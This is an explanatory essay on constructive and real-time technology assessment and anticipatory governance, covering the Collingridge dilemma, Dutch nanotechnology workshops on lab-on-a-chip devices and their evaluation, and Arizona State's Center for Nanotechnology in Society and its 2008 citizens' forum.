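# Anticipatory governance and real-time technology assessment applied to AI

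## What constructive and real-time technology assessment are

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, meant to inform decisions about it. Experts have usually done this from outside, in reports for legislators and ministries. Two approaches instead place the study inside research and design, while the people building the technology can still make different choices. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) took shape in the Netherlands in the 1980s, and two American policy scholars proposed real-time technology assessment in 2002. Both approaches had large trials in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, where the wider programme became known as anticipatory governance. Researchers have since applied the methods to geoengineering and artificial intelligence.

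Both approaches respond to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to say what ought to change. By the time the effects are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Today the effects are well known, but change is hard because so many other technologies depend on the car.

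Collingridge thought that better forecasting would never solve this and recommended corrigible decisions, whose mistakes are discovered quickly and cost little to undo. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features he found to hinder correction: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, as in nuclear power or the US space shuttle. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that a developer who can foresee nothing cannot tell how much of it to pay for. For example, nobody in 1908 could have priced the monitoring of air for exhaust fumes. Croy thinks that most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that forecasts of their effects become reliable gradually.

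The historical record partly supports Croy. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the dilemma has been mild where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a novel engine emits known pollutants. Regulators have also coped well where they could build precaution into a small number of facilities, as with civil aviation and nuclear plants. They have had more trouble with risks that depend on how people and politics respond to an invention, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI models fit both of these harder cases fairly well.

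### Reports from outside

The best-known body doing the older kind of assessment was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress from 1974 until it closed in 1995. By the Wilson Center's count, it produced 750 reports and technical assessments. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, judges the reports rigorous and good value for money but finds faults in the model. A report typically took two years, which some members of Congress thought too slow for legislation. The office also treated ethical and social effects unevenly and never developed a way to include the informed views of lay people.

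In *Real-time technology assessment*, the paper that launched the American approach, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) make a different complaint, which a faster and fairer OTA would not have resolved. An assessment usually began only when politicians asked for one, and its readers were legislators. The scientists and engineers whose work it described had no part in it. Society could respond to a technology but not help make it, although the OTA's charter had asked for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts".

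By 2002 American science agencies had a second model, which was to fund research on the ethical, legal and social implications of large programmes, most famously the Human Genome Project, out of the programmes' own budgets. This research ran at the same time as the science, which dealt with the problem of lateness. But Guston and Sarewitz, citing two earlier critiques, say that it was poorly integrated with both science policy and the science itself.

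Public participation does not solve the problem by itself either. In a Danish-style consensus conference, a panel of lay people questions experts and writes a statement of its conclusions. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, points out that such exercises, like expert reports, generally deal with options that engineers have already designed, so they can shape policy towards the technology without changing the technology itself. Schot traces this to a division of labour in modern societies, where laboratory researchers develop things without having to consider their effects and regulators set limits afterwards. Schot thinks this arrangement tends to produce devices added at the end, such as chimney filters and catalytic converters, which have not come close to solving the problem.

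### Constructive technology assessment

In 1984 a Dutch government memorandum called for assessment that would continuously inform decisions, and two years later the government set up the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA). NOTA sponsored much of the early work on CTA. One of its studies recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1% of its funds on assessment from the start. After an evaluation in 1992, the organisation, renamed the Rathenau Institute, turned towards serving parliament and public debate, and CTA lost its first institutional home.

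Schot and Rip (1997) give the standard statement of constructive technology assessment (CTA) in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*. They shift the focus from assessing a technology's impacts to broadening its design, development and implementation. That means considering more aspects of the technology, involving more kinds of people early, and basing any intervention on an understanding of how technologies develop. They describe CTA as "modulation" of developments already under way, so practitioners have to know where a field is heading and which choices will soon be unavailable.

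Schot's encyclopedia entry, *Constructive Technology Assessment*, uses the idea of a script to explain why involving more people should change a design. In technology studies, a script is the set of assumptions about users, rules and infrastructure that designers build into a product, often without noticing. Early telephone companies, for example, sold the telephone as a practical tool for business and the household and tried to discourage frivolous chat. They took some time to see that chat was a market. If customers had been involved earlier, somebody might have questioned the script before the companies acted on it.

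Guston and Sarewitz credit CTA with three tools:

- Socio-technical mapping combines a survey of who has a stake in a technology with a plot of its recent technical development.
- Early and controlled experiment puts the technology to use on a small scale, so that unexpected effects appear while developers can still correct them.
- Dialogue between innovators and the public helps to spell out what people want from the technology, which developers otherwise guess at.

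Schot and Rip also name three general strategies. In technology forcing, an authority sets a requirement that existing products cannot satisfy and leaves developers to work out how to satisfy it. Schot counts this as CTA because a well-designed requirement can make developers, users and regulators respond to one another even if they never meet. Strategic niche management temporarily shelters a promising technology from ordinary competition so that its makers, users and the rules around it can adjust together. Loci for alignment are places, such as a standing forum or a joint platform, where those who promote a technology and those who want to restrain it can bring their plans into line.

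Schot judges a process by whether participants regularly anticipate effects, whether they treat technical and social design as one task (he calls this reflexivity), and whether they learn. This learning has two levels, finding out what users and regulators want from the design and questioning those wants. CTA does not require a particular outcome, so developing wind power is not CTA merely because wind power is clean. Many processes that look participatory also fail Schot's criteria. In 1995 residents of Groningen held four workshops and came up with several feasible traffic systems for their congested city, but the traffic engineers did not attend, so for Schot the essential element was missing.

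Schot seems to have changed his view of broad participation. The 2001 article treats broadening participation as an end in itself, while the encyclopedia entry says that it is not, and that broader participation is better only where the process leaves room for anticipation, reflexivity and learning. Genus and Stirling observe that CTA has mostly involved scientists, funders, policy makers and firms, and has involved citizens and campaigning organisations much less.

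### Real-time technology assessment and anticipatory governance

Real-time technology assessment is Guston and Sarewitz's programme of social research that runs alongside laboratory research and feeds into it. It links four kinds of work: historical analogies, maps of the research field, tracking of public attitudes, and joint assessment of possible effects. These methods were all familiar in 2002, but the proposal to run them together from the outset, as part of the research enterprise, was new.

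Guston and Sarewitz place real-time technology assessment on the same path as CTA but state three differences, though they doubt that CTA has a canonical form. First, real-time assessment uses opinion polls, focus groups and scenarios to draw out values and explore outcomes, rather than experimenting with new technologies, because it takes place while the knowledge is still being produced. Second, it tracks how knowledge, perceptions and values change over time, using surveys and analysis of media content to spot problems early. Third, it studies past technologies alongside possible futures, so a team studying artificial cells, for example, would look at how the public received organ transplants and genetically modified crops.

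Real-time assessment's lack of experiments probably matters most in practice. The people running a CTA exercise can give users a prototype and watch what happens. Real-time assessment informs researchers and engages them in conversation, but depends on them to act on what they learn.

Guston and Sarewitz also expected practical problems. Nanotechnology was already too large and varied for a single assessment, so they advised starting with pilot projects that were likely to succeed. They thought that people with no visible stake in a laboratory's work might not turn up, and that payment might be necessary. They proposed funding the work with a small percentage of each research programme's budget, as the genome project had done. They guessed that broad acceptance could take decades, as it had for energy efficiency in industry.

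Anticipatory governance is the broader aim that this research came to serve. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defines it as a capacity, extended throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three main activities: foresight, which describes several plausible futures for discussion; engagement, a two-way exchange between researchers and the public; and integration, in which social scientists work closely with technical teams and may prompt small changes to research in progress, called midstream modulation. Guston adds that the three must happen together, because the public needs scenarios to discuss and laboratory researchers need to hear what the public values.

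In 2002 Guston and Sarewitz wrote that technological change was largely unpredictable and "thus not subject to anticipatory governance". By 2010 Guston had separated anticipation from prediction altogether. He traced the word to Latin roots that mean taking possession beforehand and stressed that it is related to "capacity". *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) replies to critics who found the programme too close to nanotechnology, which is hard to delimit; to a public that knew almost nothing about nanotechnology; and to the scientists, whose overconfidence the programme might end up sharing. The article concedes that anticipatory governance may not be a complete solution and defends it as a way to let previously excluded people offer visions of the future.

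### Acting without a forecast

Guston and Sarewitz argue that assessing a technology early can be useful even when its effects are unpredictable, because societies routinely act sensibly on matters they cannot predict. Nobody can predict an individual hurricane far in advance, yet building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The US Federal Reserve steers the economy by making small changes in interest rates and watching the results. Such cases require a habit of taking modest steps, good monitoring and a willingness to adjust.

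They apply this to the nanotechnology debate of the time. The US government was spending more than $400 million in fiscal year 2001 on the promise of sweeping benefits, while the technology entrepreneur Bill Joy was warning of disaster from self-replicating machines. A laboratory needed a way to notice, as the work went on, which applications worried people and which research choices might avoid those worries, and it could do this without settling which forecast was right.

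The argument is sound within limits, but its examples are favourable cases. Engineers already know what a hurricane does to a roof, whereas a new technology may do a kind of harm that nobody is measuring. A central bank can reverse a rate change at its next meeting, but the release of self-sustaining artificial cells into the environment, one of Guston and Sarewitz's own examples, might be irreversible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a similar caution about environmental regulation, which has tended to lag behind the damage and then catch up. This counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Guston and Sarewitz themselves say that small steps favour manageable consequences without ensuring them. Their case is strongest where errors show up quickly and people can still undo them. Croy's objection stands for other cases, because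 knowing whether errors will show up quickly and be reversible already takes some ability to predict.

### What would count as evidence

Guston and Sarewitz hypothesize that deliberation between researchers and lay people will lead researchers to make choices that increase the desirable effects of their work and reduce the undesirable ones. They call this hypothesis testable and sketch a test. Assessors and a laboratory write a scenario of the technology's impact. Discussion with lay people produces two alternative scenarios, and the researchers talk these over with colleagues and perhaps change their plans. Interviews, surveys or diaries record what participants do. Finally, the project documents whether one of the alternatives came about instead of the original scenario.

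The original scenario was only a guess, so its failure to come true is weak evidence that the discussions changed anything. Crediting the discussions would require a comparison, such as similar laboratories that held none, and preferably an evaluator who had not organised the exercise. It also helps to separate four claims that people tend to combine when they say "it worked".

| Step | What changes | What would show it |
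|---|---|---|
| 1. Talk | Participants raise questions or see options that they had missed | Interviews, diaries or recordings from before and after |
| 2. Decisions | A team alters an experiment, a research priority, a budget or a policy | Dated records of the choice, and grounds for thinking the team would not have made it anyway |
| 3. Products | The thing that the team builds or releases is different | Comparison with earlier plans, or with what similar teams built |
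| 4. Effects on society | People outside the project gain a benefit or escape a harm | Measurement over years, with a comparison case |

Each later step is harder to prove because more time passes and more causes intervene. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next, since a researcher may talk with new insight about privacy and still run the same experiment as before. Schot's criteria of anticipation, reflexivity and learning describe the quality of a process, and on their own they cover only the first step. The claim that CTA will eventually produce better outcomes is an explicit assumption in the 2001 article.

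One of the early Dutch cases that Schot reviews shows how this sorting works. In the 1990s a government programme on sustainable technology brought together firms, universities, supermarkets, and consumer and environmental groups for three meetings on new protein foods that might displace meat. Participants came to understand one another's constraints better, which is a change in talk. Developers also learned that they had neglected taste and texture, and they redirected their research. Several firms and universities started new research programmes, so the exercise arguably reached the second step too. Schot reports no finished product, and notes that the participants never discussed the values behind what people eat.

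PRISMA, a NOTA project to introduce cleaner technology in firms, got somewhat further. Some firms began to take environmental effects into account in their designs, which comes close to the third step. However, the project drifted towards small, easily adopted changes, and Schot does not compare the participating firms with firms that did not take part.

The expansion of Rotterdam harbour is a less clear case. In 1996 the Dutch cabinet set aside a year for open debate on whether the port needed more space. The final decision was to build, and 71% of the participants surveyed said that citizens had had little influence on the outcome. Yet the decision also provided for studies of whether some polluting activities could move out of the harbour, and Schot is confident that this "would never have happened without the open planning process". Both judgements may be right, because the survey asked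 about the outcome as a whole, while Schot is referring to particular conditions attached to it. But his claim is one observer's view of what would otherwise have happened, and there is no comparison case to test it against.

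## The Dutch nanotechnology programme and its lab-on-a-chip workshops

Nanotechnologists were the next to take up CTA. David Reinhoudt was acting director of NanoNed, a Dutch research consortium that joined eight research institutions with industrial partners such as Philips. In 2002 he saw that American science officials were discussing the social implications of nanotechnology, and he wanted to do something similar before anyone pressed him to. He asked Arie Rip, Schot's co-author on the standard statement of CTA, to spend a million euros on an assessment programme, and told him that a write-up of a few pages would be enough. The money came out of NanoNed's research funds, so its scientists were paying for an assessment of their own field.

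The programme started in 2003 under Rip's leadership. It supported doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who ran almost twenty workshops and worked on eight doctoral theses, one of them funded by the University of Twente. The theses covered subjects including food packaging, organic electronics, the images people use to present nanotechnology, and how research councils respond to a new field.

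Government agencies and NanoNed's reviewers considered the assessment programme very important, so having one gave the consortium credibility. The social scientists gained access to laboratories and planning meetings. However, a consortium can gain most of that credibility even if its scientists change nothing in response to the assessment.

### From a map of the field to a workshop

The analyst first maps who is working on the technology, what they expect from it, and which devices guide their work, and then looks for choices that are becoming hard to reverse. *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (Van Merkerk, 2007) applies this method to the lab-on-a-chip, a device that guides fluids through tiny channels so that, for example, a nurse can test blood at the bedside instead of sending it to a laboratory.

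Van Merkerk calls such choices emerging irreversibilities, meaning patterns in how people collaborate, solve problems or spend money that make some later actions easier and others harder. For example, biologists who experimented with living cells often chose polymers as the chip material, and companies later began to produce polymer chips too. Such a pattern grows stronger as it spreads from single laboratories to a whole industry, and as people repeat it without having to justify it. But some biologists still used other materials, so the choice was not locked in, and van Merkerk concluded that many directions were still open after more than 15 years of development. He could not measure how strong any pattern was, because a pattern's strength shows when somebody tries to go against it, and he had too little data on such attempts.

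Next come the socio-technical scenarios, stories of how a technology and its users, rivals and regulators might develop together. Rip's group tried to base them on pressures that already existed, because the promises people make about a new technology are often inflated. In food packaging, for example, manufacturers and retailers were holding back from nanotechnology because they did not know how consumers would react or what regulators would require. Everyone was waiting for someone else. The researcher wrote three stories of how the waiting might end:

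- Academic and industrial scientists collaborate, but they produce only niche products.
- Worries about health and the prospect of strict regulation drive small companies away, while large firms welcome the greater certainty and proceed cautiously.
- A few organisers persuade consumer groups and risk researchers to join a consortium, which gives the work legitimacy and attracts new money.

Developers then discuss the scenarios in a workshop with people who will have to decide whether to use, pay for or permit the technology. Rip's group calls the developers "enactors". They identify with the project and tend to see the rest of society as obstacles to it. The others are "comparative selectors", who have several ways of solving their problem and can compare their costs and risks. The same organisation can take either position. Greenpeace Germany, normally an outside critic, became an enactor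 when it worked with scientists and a firm on an environmentally friendly fridge. In the workshop, enactors hear from people whose business or permission they will need, while nobody has to commit to anything.

An analyst has to know a field well to write scenarios that such people will take seriously. Douglas Robinson, one of the doctoral researchers, learned the field by visiting laboratories, conferences and planning meetings in a European network on nanotechnology for the life sciences. He and Rip called this "insertion". Unlike an embedded researcher, who usually stays with one technical team, an inserted analyst moves among laboratories, industry meetings and public debates, and so can notice patterns that are hard to see from a single laboratory. Hosts welcome analysts who offer useful analysis, but analysts have to keep some distance because their hosts may press them to become colleagues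 or treat them as a support service.

In 2004 the nanoscientists regarded the social scientists as intruders, but within several years they welcomed them. Rip and Robinson attributed this change mainly to outside pressure from people who raised concerns about risk and called for responsible development. They also found that workshops were less successful when participants had little at stake.

But insertion makes evaluation harder, because an analyst who has spent years in a field and needs its members' goodwill is not a detached judge of whether the analyst's work has changed them.

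### Three steps and four workshops

Between May 2005 and February 2006, van Merkerk tested the method on lab-on-a-chip technology in the Netherlands, using an evaluation he had designed beforehand. He limited the subject to medical diagnostics so that participants would have enough in common for a useful discussion.

Participants first received two three-page texts, one on the history of the field and one on the science, so that a doctor or an insurer would not start too far behind the engineers. Each person then built a scenario during an interview of one to two hours. Van Merkerk asked them to cover technical, economic, political and socio-cultural aspects and to say how these affected one another. He collected 54 scenarios and put anonymous versions on a website for the other participants to read.

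The third step was a one-afternoon workshop. Participants sat at computers that collected the whole group's ideas and votes. They held discussions for two rounds, then spent a third listing possible uses of the technology in particular settings, such as a heart-attack test for general practitioners. In the last round they scored their favourite uses for feasibility and desirability. The aim was to widen participants' views and improve their understanding of how innovation works, so the group did not have to agree.

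Van Merkerk held four workshops, two for insiders, mostly scientists and companies, and two for mixed groups. In each pair, one workshop began with participants presenting their scenarios, and the other began with a vote on which issues to discuss, from a list of those on which the 54 scenarios differed most.

Fifty people took part, about 90% of those Van Merkerk had invited. The insider workshops had ten scientists, eleven people from companies, two from research institutes and two business consultants. The mixed workshops had four scientists, six people from companies, five health care professionals, three policy makers, three people from institutes, two health insurers and two venture capitalists. Van Merkerk thinks attendance was high partly because he had already met everyone for an interview and had promised that the whole project would take no more than a day of their time.

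By his account, the thirteen participants in the mixed workshop on 1 February 2006 chose among ten issues. The likely market in 2010 received eight votes, the desirability of self-testing five, and privacy and the availability of genetic information none. The discussion soon turned to the health care market, which participants found opaque, and to who should invest in devices that would benefit society but that nobody was developing. Some suggested small coalitions to pay for experiments, and others questioned a health care professional about the cost of showing that a test is worth its price. The group listed more than fifty uses in ten minutes of brainstorming. Near the end, somebody asked why hardly anyone used the good applications that already existed, and nobody had a clear answer.

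### Two months later

Van Merkerk waited two months before telephoning all fifty participants, because people in a closed meeting feel fewer of the constraints of their jobs. He asked what had changed in their work, pressed them for examples, and asked repeatedly whether the workshops had caused the change. He then sorted the answers under six indicators, three on the uptake and use of knowledge and three close to Schot's criteria for a good CTA process.

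| Indicator | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced knowledge | Wanted to change their scenario, at least in its details | 85% |
| Changed attitudes and opinions | Now considered more actors or aspects in their work | 75% |
| Action | Started something new, such as a project or collaboration | A few people |
| Anticipation | Mentioned longer-term developments when revising their scenario | Almost nobody |
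| Reflection | Mainly the same answers as for changed attitudes | 75% |
| Learning | Factual: the same answers as for knowledge. Deeper: expected to respond differently to requests to collaborate | 85% factual, about 50% deeper |

The six findings overlap because van Merkerk used the same answers under more than one heading. He acknowledges this and recommends more distinct indicators for future work. The result for anticipation is awkward for a method meant to make people think ahead, but the test was narrow. Participants had already described the future in their scenarios, and he counted only what they added afterwards.

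Participants often learned specific things. Nine participants from different workshops said they were now more aware of how health insurers affect innovation. Two had realised that hospitals might adopt bedside tests to save staff time. In one insider workshop, a company representative told the scientists that their complex chips were hard to integrate into industrial products, and that they should work with companies earlier and use techniques suited to mass production. One scientist brought this up again two months later. More than 70% of participants said they now described the field differently to their colleagues.

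Of the 75% who now considered more actors or aspects, only about a quarter, or roughly nine people, reported some change of strategy. At least one of these changes was only a plan to involve more parties, such as the government. A few people had arranged to meet other participants or had developed an idea further inside their own organisation. No new action linked an insider with an outsider, although the mixed workshops had given them a chance to connect.

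The four workshops had somewhat different results. In the insider workshop that began with presentations, only about 40% of participants said they now considered more actors or aspects. A third of that afternoon had gone to an argument between those who expected complex chips to revolutionise health care and those who thought existing technology could already do the job. After the mixed workshops, about 60% said they saw collaboration differently, compared with 40% and 25% after the two insider workshops. Van Merkerk recommends a mixed group that begins by voting on issues, but notes that four workshops are a limited basis for general conclusions.

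The comparison is weaker than the percentages make it look, because each workshop had only twelve or thirteen people and one long quarrel could change the figures a good deal. The outsiders in the mixed groups may also have had more to learn about the field, regardless of the format.

Outsiders broadened the discussion in the mixed groups, but they could not check the developers' technical promises as well as other developers could. When outsiders asked about technical limits, the scientists told them there were hardly any, and the conversation moved on. Van Merkerk remarks that the same scientists would probably have had to qualify such claims back in the laboratory. In the insider workshops, participants kept disputing what was technically feasible.

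### Why so little action followed

Immediately after the workshops, 98% of participants were interested in some kind of follow-up, and more than 70% expected the experience to affect their work. Two months later, most of those expectations had not been met. Van Merkerk paraphrases a scientist who was "full of plans" on the train home but had since neither changed their research nor written new proposals.

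He offers several explanations. Daily work pushes new ideas into the background. Some people have to wait for an opportunity, and one scientist said that changes would be possible only when new projects began. Research on how people use knowledge suggests that contact with another profession mostly changes how they understand a problem, while for practical steps they rely on their own colleagues. The trial was also small, at about one day per person.

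All of this is plausible, but only later interviews could show whether people had postponed action or dropped it, and van Merkerk carried out only one systematic round. He recommends another after six to twelve months. He would also replace the single event with a series of meetings, scheduled jointly with the participants.

The one piece of later evidence comes from a telephone call in the spring of 2007 between van Merkerk and Albert van den Berg, a workshop participant and professor of lab-on-a-chip technology. Van den Berg said that a company formed out of his research group was now involving various stakeholders, including a health insurer, and that he considered this one of the most important results of the workshops. This would be the best example of a changed decision in the trial, but van Merkerk says that the link with the insurer was not a direct effect of the workshops, and adds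 in a note that his own later actions helped bring it about. The two men had also written an article together calling for meetings of this kind. The case shows the practical difficulty with insertion, because the evaluator had become one of the causes of the outcome he was evaluating.

The trial provides fairly good evidence of a change in talk, the first step on the ladder set out earlier. The interviews covered every participant and took place after the first enthusiasm had worn off. But participants were describing their own progress to the man who had organised the workshops, and there was no comparison group. For changed decisions, the second step, there are only a few small cases, and there is no evidence of changed products or effects on society.

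Van Merkerk nevertheless concludes that the method can improve the quality of innovation and at least partly get around the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody in the trial is known to have changed a technology, so this follows only if broader views count as better innovation in themselves. The earlier Dutch meetings on protein foods were measured less well but seem to have achieved more, perhaps because the participants met three times.

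### Who was not in the room

No patients attended the workshops, although a patient-oriented organisation took part. Van Merkerk observed that, when discussing patients, other participants spoke as if they knew what patients would want.

Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019), in *Making the invisible visible*, see this as a general weakness of technology assessment with stakeholders, because when only organised groups are invited, other citizens are unlikely to have a voice. The choice of participants also affects the agenda. Citing Robinson's thesis, they note that start-up firms and regulation have dominated some CTA workshops. Lay people in other exercises have discussed whether a technology is desirable and what it means for a good life, but those discussions have rarely led to plans for action. Developers also tend to dismiss as "soft" the worries that nobody can quantify, such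 as whether a food is natural.

The vote in which privacy received no support fits this criticism. It is weak evidence, because it shows only what one group preferred to discuss on one afternoon, but patients might well have voted differently.

Workshops also work less well when participants have unequal power, as when a start-up meets the insurer that decides whether to reimburse its product. Some participants can also argue better than others. One person in van Merkerk's trial, who came from neither medicine nor the technology, found the workshop useful but had trouble joining in. A meeting about a technology's uses can also leave out larger questions, such as whether the technology should go ahead at all or what the government should require of every developer.

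Agreement among participants does not bind people who did not take part. In France, researchers and local stakeholders designed a field trial of genetically modified vines together, but opponents of genetic modification destroyed the plants in 2010.

CTA's practitioners reply that their workshops aim mainly at better technology in a better society, not at democratising technology, so they work with people who can alter a design, buy it or regulate it. In their view, public engagement exercises often consult people with little or no influence, and policy makers then use the results when it suits them. They describe CTA as a soft intervention that tries to influence developers through discussion and information but cannot compel them. This lack of power is probably also why developers let them in. Reinhoudt had little to fear from a programme that could not stop a project, and Robinson needed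 the nanoscientists' consent to spend years among them.

The reply explains how CTA gains access, but it does less to defend the results. If CTA concentrates on developers, buyers and regulators because they can act, it matters a good deal that so few of them did so in van Merkerk's trial. Workshops that leave out the wider public give up some legitimacy to gain influence, but the trial found little influence.

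NanoNed's successor, NanoNextNL, relied less on goodwill. From 2011 it had its own assessment programme, which Harro van Lente directed. The consortium made risk analysis and technology assessment (RATA) a separate research theme and also required participants to consider the risks and social aspects of their own projects. Van Wezel and van Lente describe the procedures and present them as an example of responsible innovation built into a research programme.

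Mandatory assessment involves researchers who would never volunteer for a workshop, but it does not give them the time or skills to do the work well. NanoNextNL's doctoral students had little time for anything outside their core research, and social science methods were very different from their own. The assessment team therefore compiled a toolbox that described and sorted the methods the students could use.

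## The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University

From October 2005 until 2016, the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU) carried out the programme of real-time technology assessment that Guston and Sarewitz had outlined in 2002. Guston directed the centre and Sarewitz was one of its senior investigators. Unlike the Dutch programme, which was funded by the scientists it studied, the centre had its own federal grant. It also recruited lay citizens, whom the Dutch workshops had mostly left out.

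### Four components and an artificial crystal

Guston and Sarewitz wanted four kinds of research to run at the same time and inform one another. One of their examples, the artificial zeolite, helps show how. Zeolites are crystals of aluminium, silicon and oxygen that are full of tiny pores. Preliminary research suggested that chemists could design the pores to capture particular organic pollutants. Crystals released into polluted air could then clean it as they floated, but people would also breathe them in.

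Case studies of past technologies look at who responded to an earlier innovation, what they did, and which channels they used. Guston and Sarewitz illustrate this component with artificial cells, but it extends easily to zeolites. Asbestos would be an obvious case, since it was a useful mineral whose fibres turned out to damage the lungs. Researchers cannot predict what zeolites will do from such a history, but they can use it to identify questions, such as whether factory workers would inhale far more of the material than the public.

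Mapping research programmes shows who is doing what. Analysts search publications, count them by place and type of organisation, interview researchers, and repeat the work over several years. They also present the maps to the scientists, who can correct them. A simple count in 1995 found that nanotechnology drew in many kinds of researcher who had little contact with one another. A map of zeolite research might show that the chemists designing the pores had no contact with specialists in lung disease.

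Communication and early warning tracks media coverage, public hopes and worries, and changes in opinion. It covers feelings as well as knowledge because some technologies frighten people. In the zeolite example, Guston and Sarewitz expected people to welcome cleaner air but worry about inhaling the crystals, and they wanted researchers to learn about such objections "before there is a show to stop". Surveys would also show which groups felt they had a stake in the research and should therefore take part in discussions.

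Assessment and choice is the exercise described earlier, in which researchers and lay people develop alternatives to the assessors' first scenario. After such a discussion, the zeolite chemists might try securing the crystals inside a filter instead of releasing them.

The zeolite is a convenient example because its main risk is easy to guess. Most people would ask about breathing in crystals without a historical study or a survey to prompt them. An effect that nobody thinks to ask about would be a harder test of the method, and researchers would probably have to rely mostly on the case studies to identify it.

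### A law, a competition and a grant

*Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) describes how Congress came to fund such work. In 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing on nanotechnology's effects on society and asked witnesses how to build research on social concerns into technical research. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act followed in December. It required federally funded nanotechnology centres to address social, ethical and environmental concerns, and to integrate research on them with the technical work "insofar as possible". The congressional staff who drafted the act knew that the Human Genome Project had kept its social research apart from the science, and one of them told Bennett and Sarewitz that integration was "common sense".

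Ordinary politics shaped the rest of the law. Senate staff pushed for a national centre because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of their committee's senior Democrat, could win it. A Democratic representative secured a clause on citizens' panels and consensus conferences in exchange for her support, although Republican staff and the Bush administration opposed the clause. Another clause, which singled out the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity", reflected the concerns of a single representative.

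Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, thought the Act could mark a radical shift in science policy because it allowed social concerns to influence technical work. But they also found an unresolved tension, since the Act urged rapid development so that the United States could keep up with foreign competitors. An official at the Department of Commerce defended early attention to ethical issues "as a business proposition". Bennett and Sarewitz noticed that the Act did not specify how the results of social research would reach decision-makers.

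In August 2004 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a competition for one centre with a budget of about $2.6 million a year, but it eventually funded a network. *Scientists to assess societal implications of nanotechnology* (2005) reported that Arizona State would receive $6.2 million and host the largest part, with a second centre at Santa Barbara and further projects at Harvard and South Carolina. Over five years, Arizona State's award came to about $1.2 million a year, roughly half the advertised budget. *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*, from ASU News, reported that the NSF later renewed the award with $6.5 million for another five years.

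The founding partners included the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the Georgia Institute of Technology, North Carolina State University and Rutgers. By 2009 nine universities were taking part.

### From four components to three capacities

The centre's research did not follow the 2002 plan exactly. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2008 to September 30, 2009* (2009) lists four programmes. One mapped research through publications and patents, and another surveyed the public and scientists. A third wrote scenarios and organised discussions of them. The last observed how working with social scientists affected laboratory researchers. Historical case studies no longer had their own programme, but some continued under other headings, including one on cochlear implants.

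The survey work produced one result that was not predicted in the 2002 plan. Researchers linked to the centre questioned a national sample of households and more than 360 leading nanotechnology researchers. The National Nanotechnology Initiative reported in *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) that the scientists expected greater benefits than the public in every category, but also saw greater risks to health and the environment. An early-warning system based only on public alarm would have missed the scientists' concerns, so a lack of public alarm is poor evidence that a technology is safe.

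The centre came closest to combining its methods in a study of nanotechnology and the brain. Researchers counted publications in the field, studied the history of implants, observed laboratory work and surveyed the public. The publication counts showed that nanotechnology was already contributing to research on repairing the brain and connecting it to machines. Most survey respondents expected only the wealthiest Americans to be able to get enhancements, and wanted the government rather than the market to set the terms of access.

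The centre called its overall aim anticipatory governance, although Guston and Sarewitz had ruled out anticipatory governance in 2002 because they considered innovation unpredictable. At that time they used the term to mean steering a technology according to a forecast. By January 2005 Sarewitz and Bennett were asking whether nanotechnology was "still amenable" to anticipatory governance. According to the abstract of the centre's award, in the copy kept by the Nanotechnology Project, the centre would develop and test new processes of anticipatory governance.

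The meaning of "anticipatory governance" had changed in the meantime. *Toward Anticipatory Governance*, a talk on nanoHUB, defines it as the ability of stakeholders and the lay public to prepare for issues before the issues become fixed in particular technologies. This preparation does not require a forecast. Guston's later definition includes managing a technology as well as preparing for it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since used the phrase for government policy on emerging technologies.

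The centre used the methods of real-time assessment to build three capacities: foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight relied on the scenarios, and engagement relied on public forums, science cafés and work with museums. For integration, social scientists worked with laboratory researchers, most systematically in the studies led by Erik Fisher. A capacity is harder to test than a forecast, which events can prove wrong, because people can judge a capacity only when somebody uses it to make a decision.

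### The 2008 citizens' forum

The centre's largest engagement exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008. CNS-ASU calls it the first deliberative citizens' forum of national scope on any science topic in the United States. It addressed human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science to extend people's abilities. According to the official account, *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008), 74 citizens took part at six universities, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California.

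The organisers adapted the Danish consensus conference to a country too large for everyone to meet in one place. Each university recruited its own panel through newspaper and internet advertisements and paid each member $500 on completion. Participants began with a 61-page background document, which an official of the Danish Board of Technology and an American nanotechnology policy expert had reviewed. It included short fictional scenes that the centre had asked scientists to check for technical plausibility. In one, a chip feeds information into people's brains while they rest, and in another, the authorities track individuals by sequencing the DNA in sewage.

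Each panel met in person for a weekend. All six panels then joined nine two-hour online sessions. In some sessions they questioned experts on subjects such as brain implants, medical regulation and ethics. During a second weekend, each panel wrote a report that all its members could accept. The organisers did not ask the panels to agree with one another.

All six panels nevertheless had strong concerns about whether regulation would be effective, and all wanted better public information. Five recommended prioritizing treatment of disease over enhancement in research funding, and five wanted fair access to the technology. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions. The panels disagreed on remedies, some proposing a new regulatory agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration.

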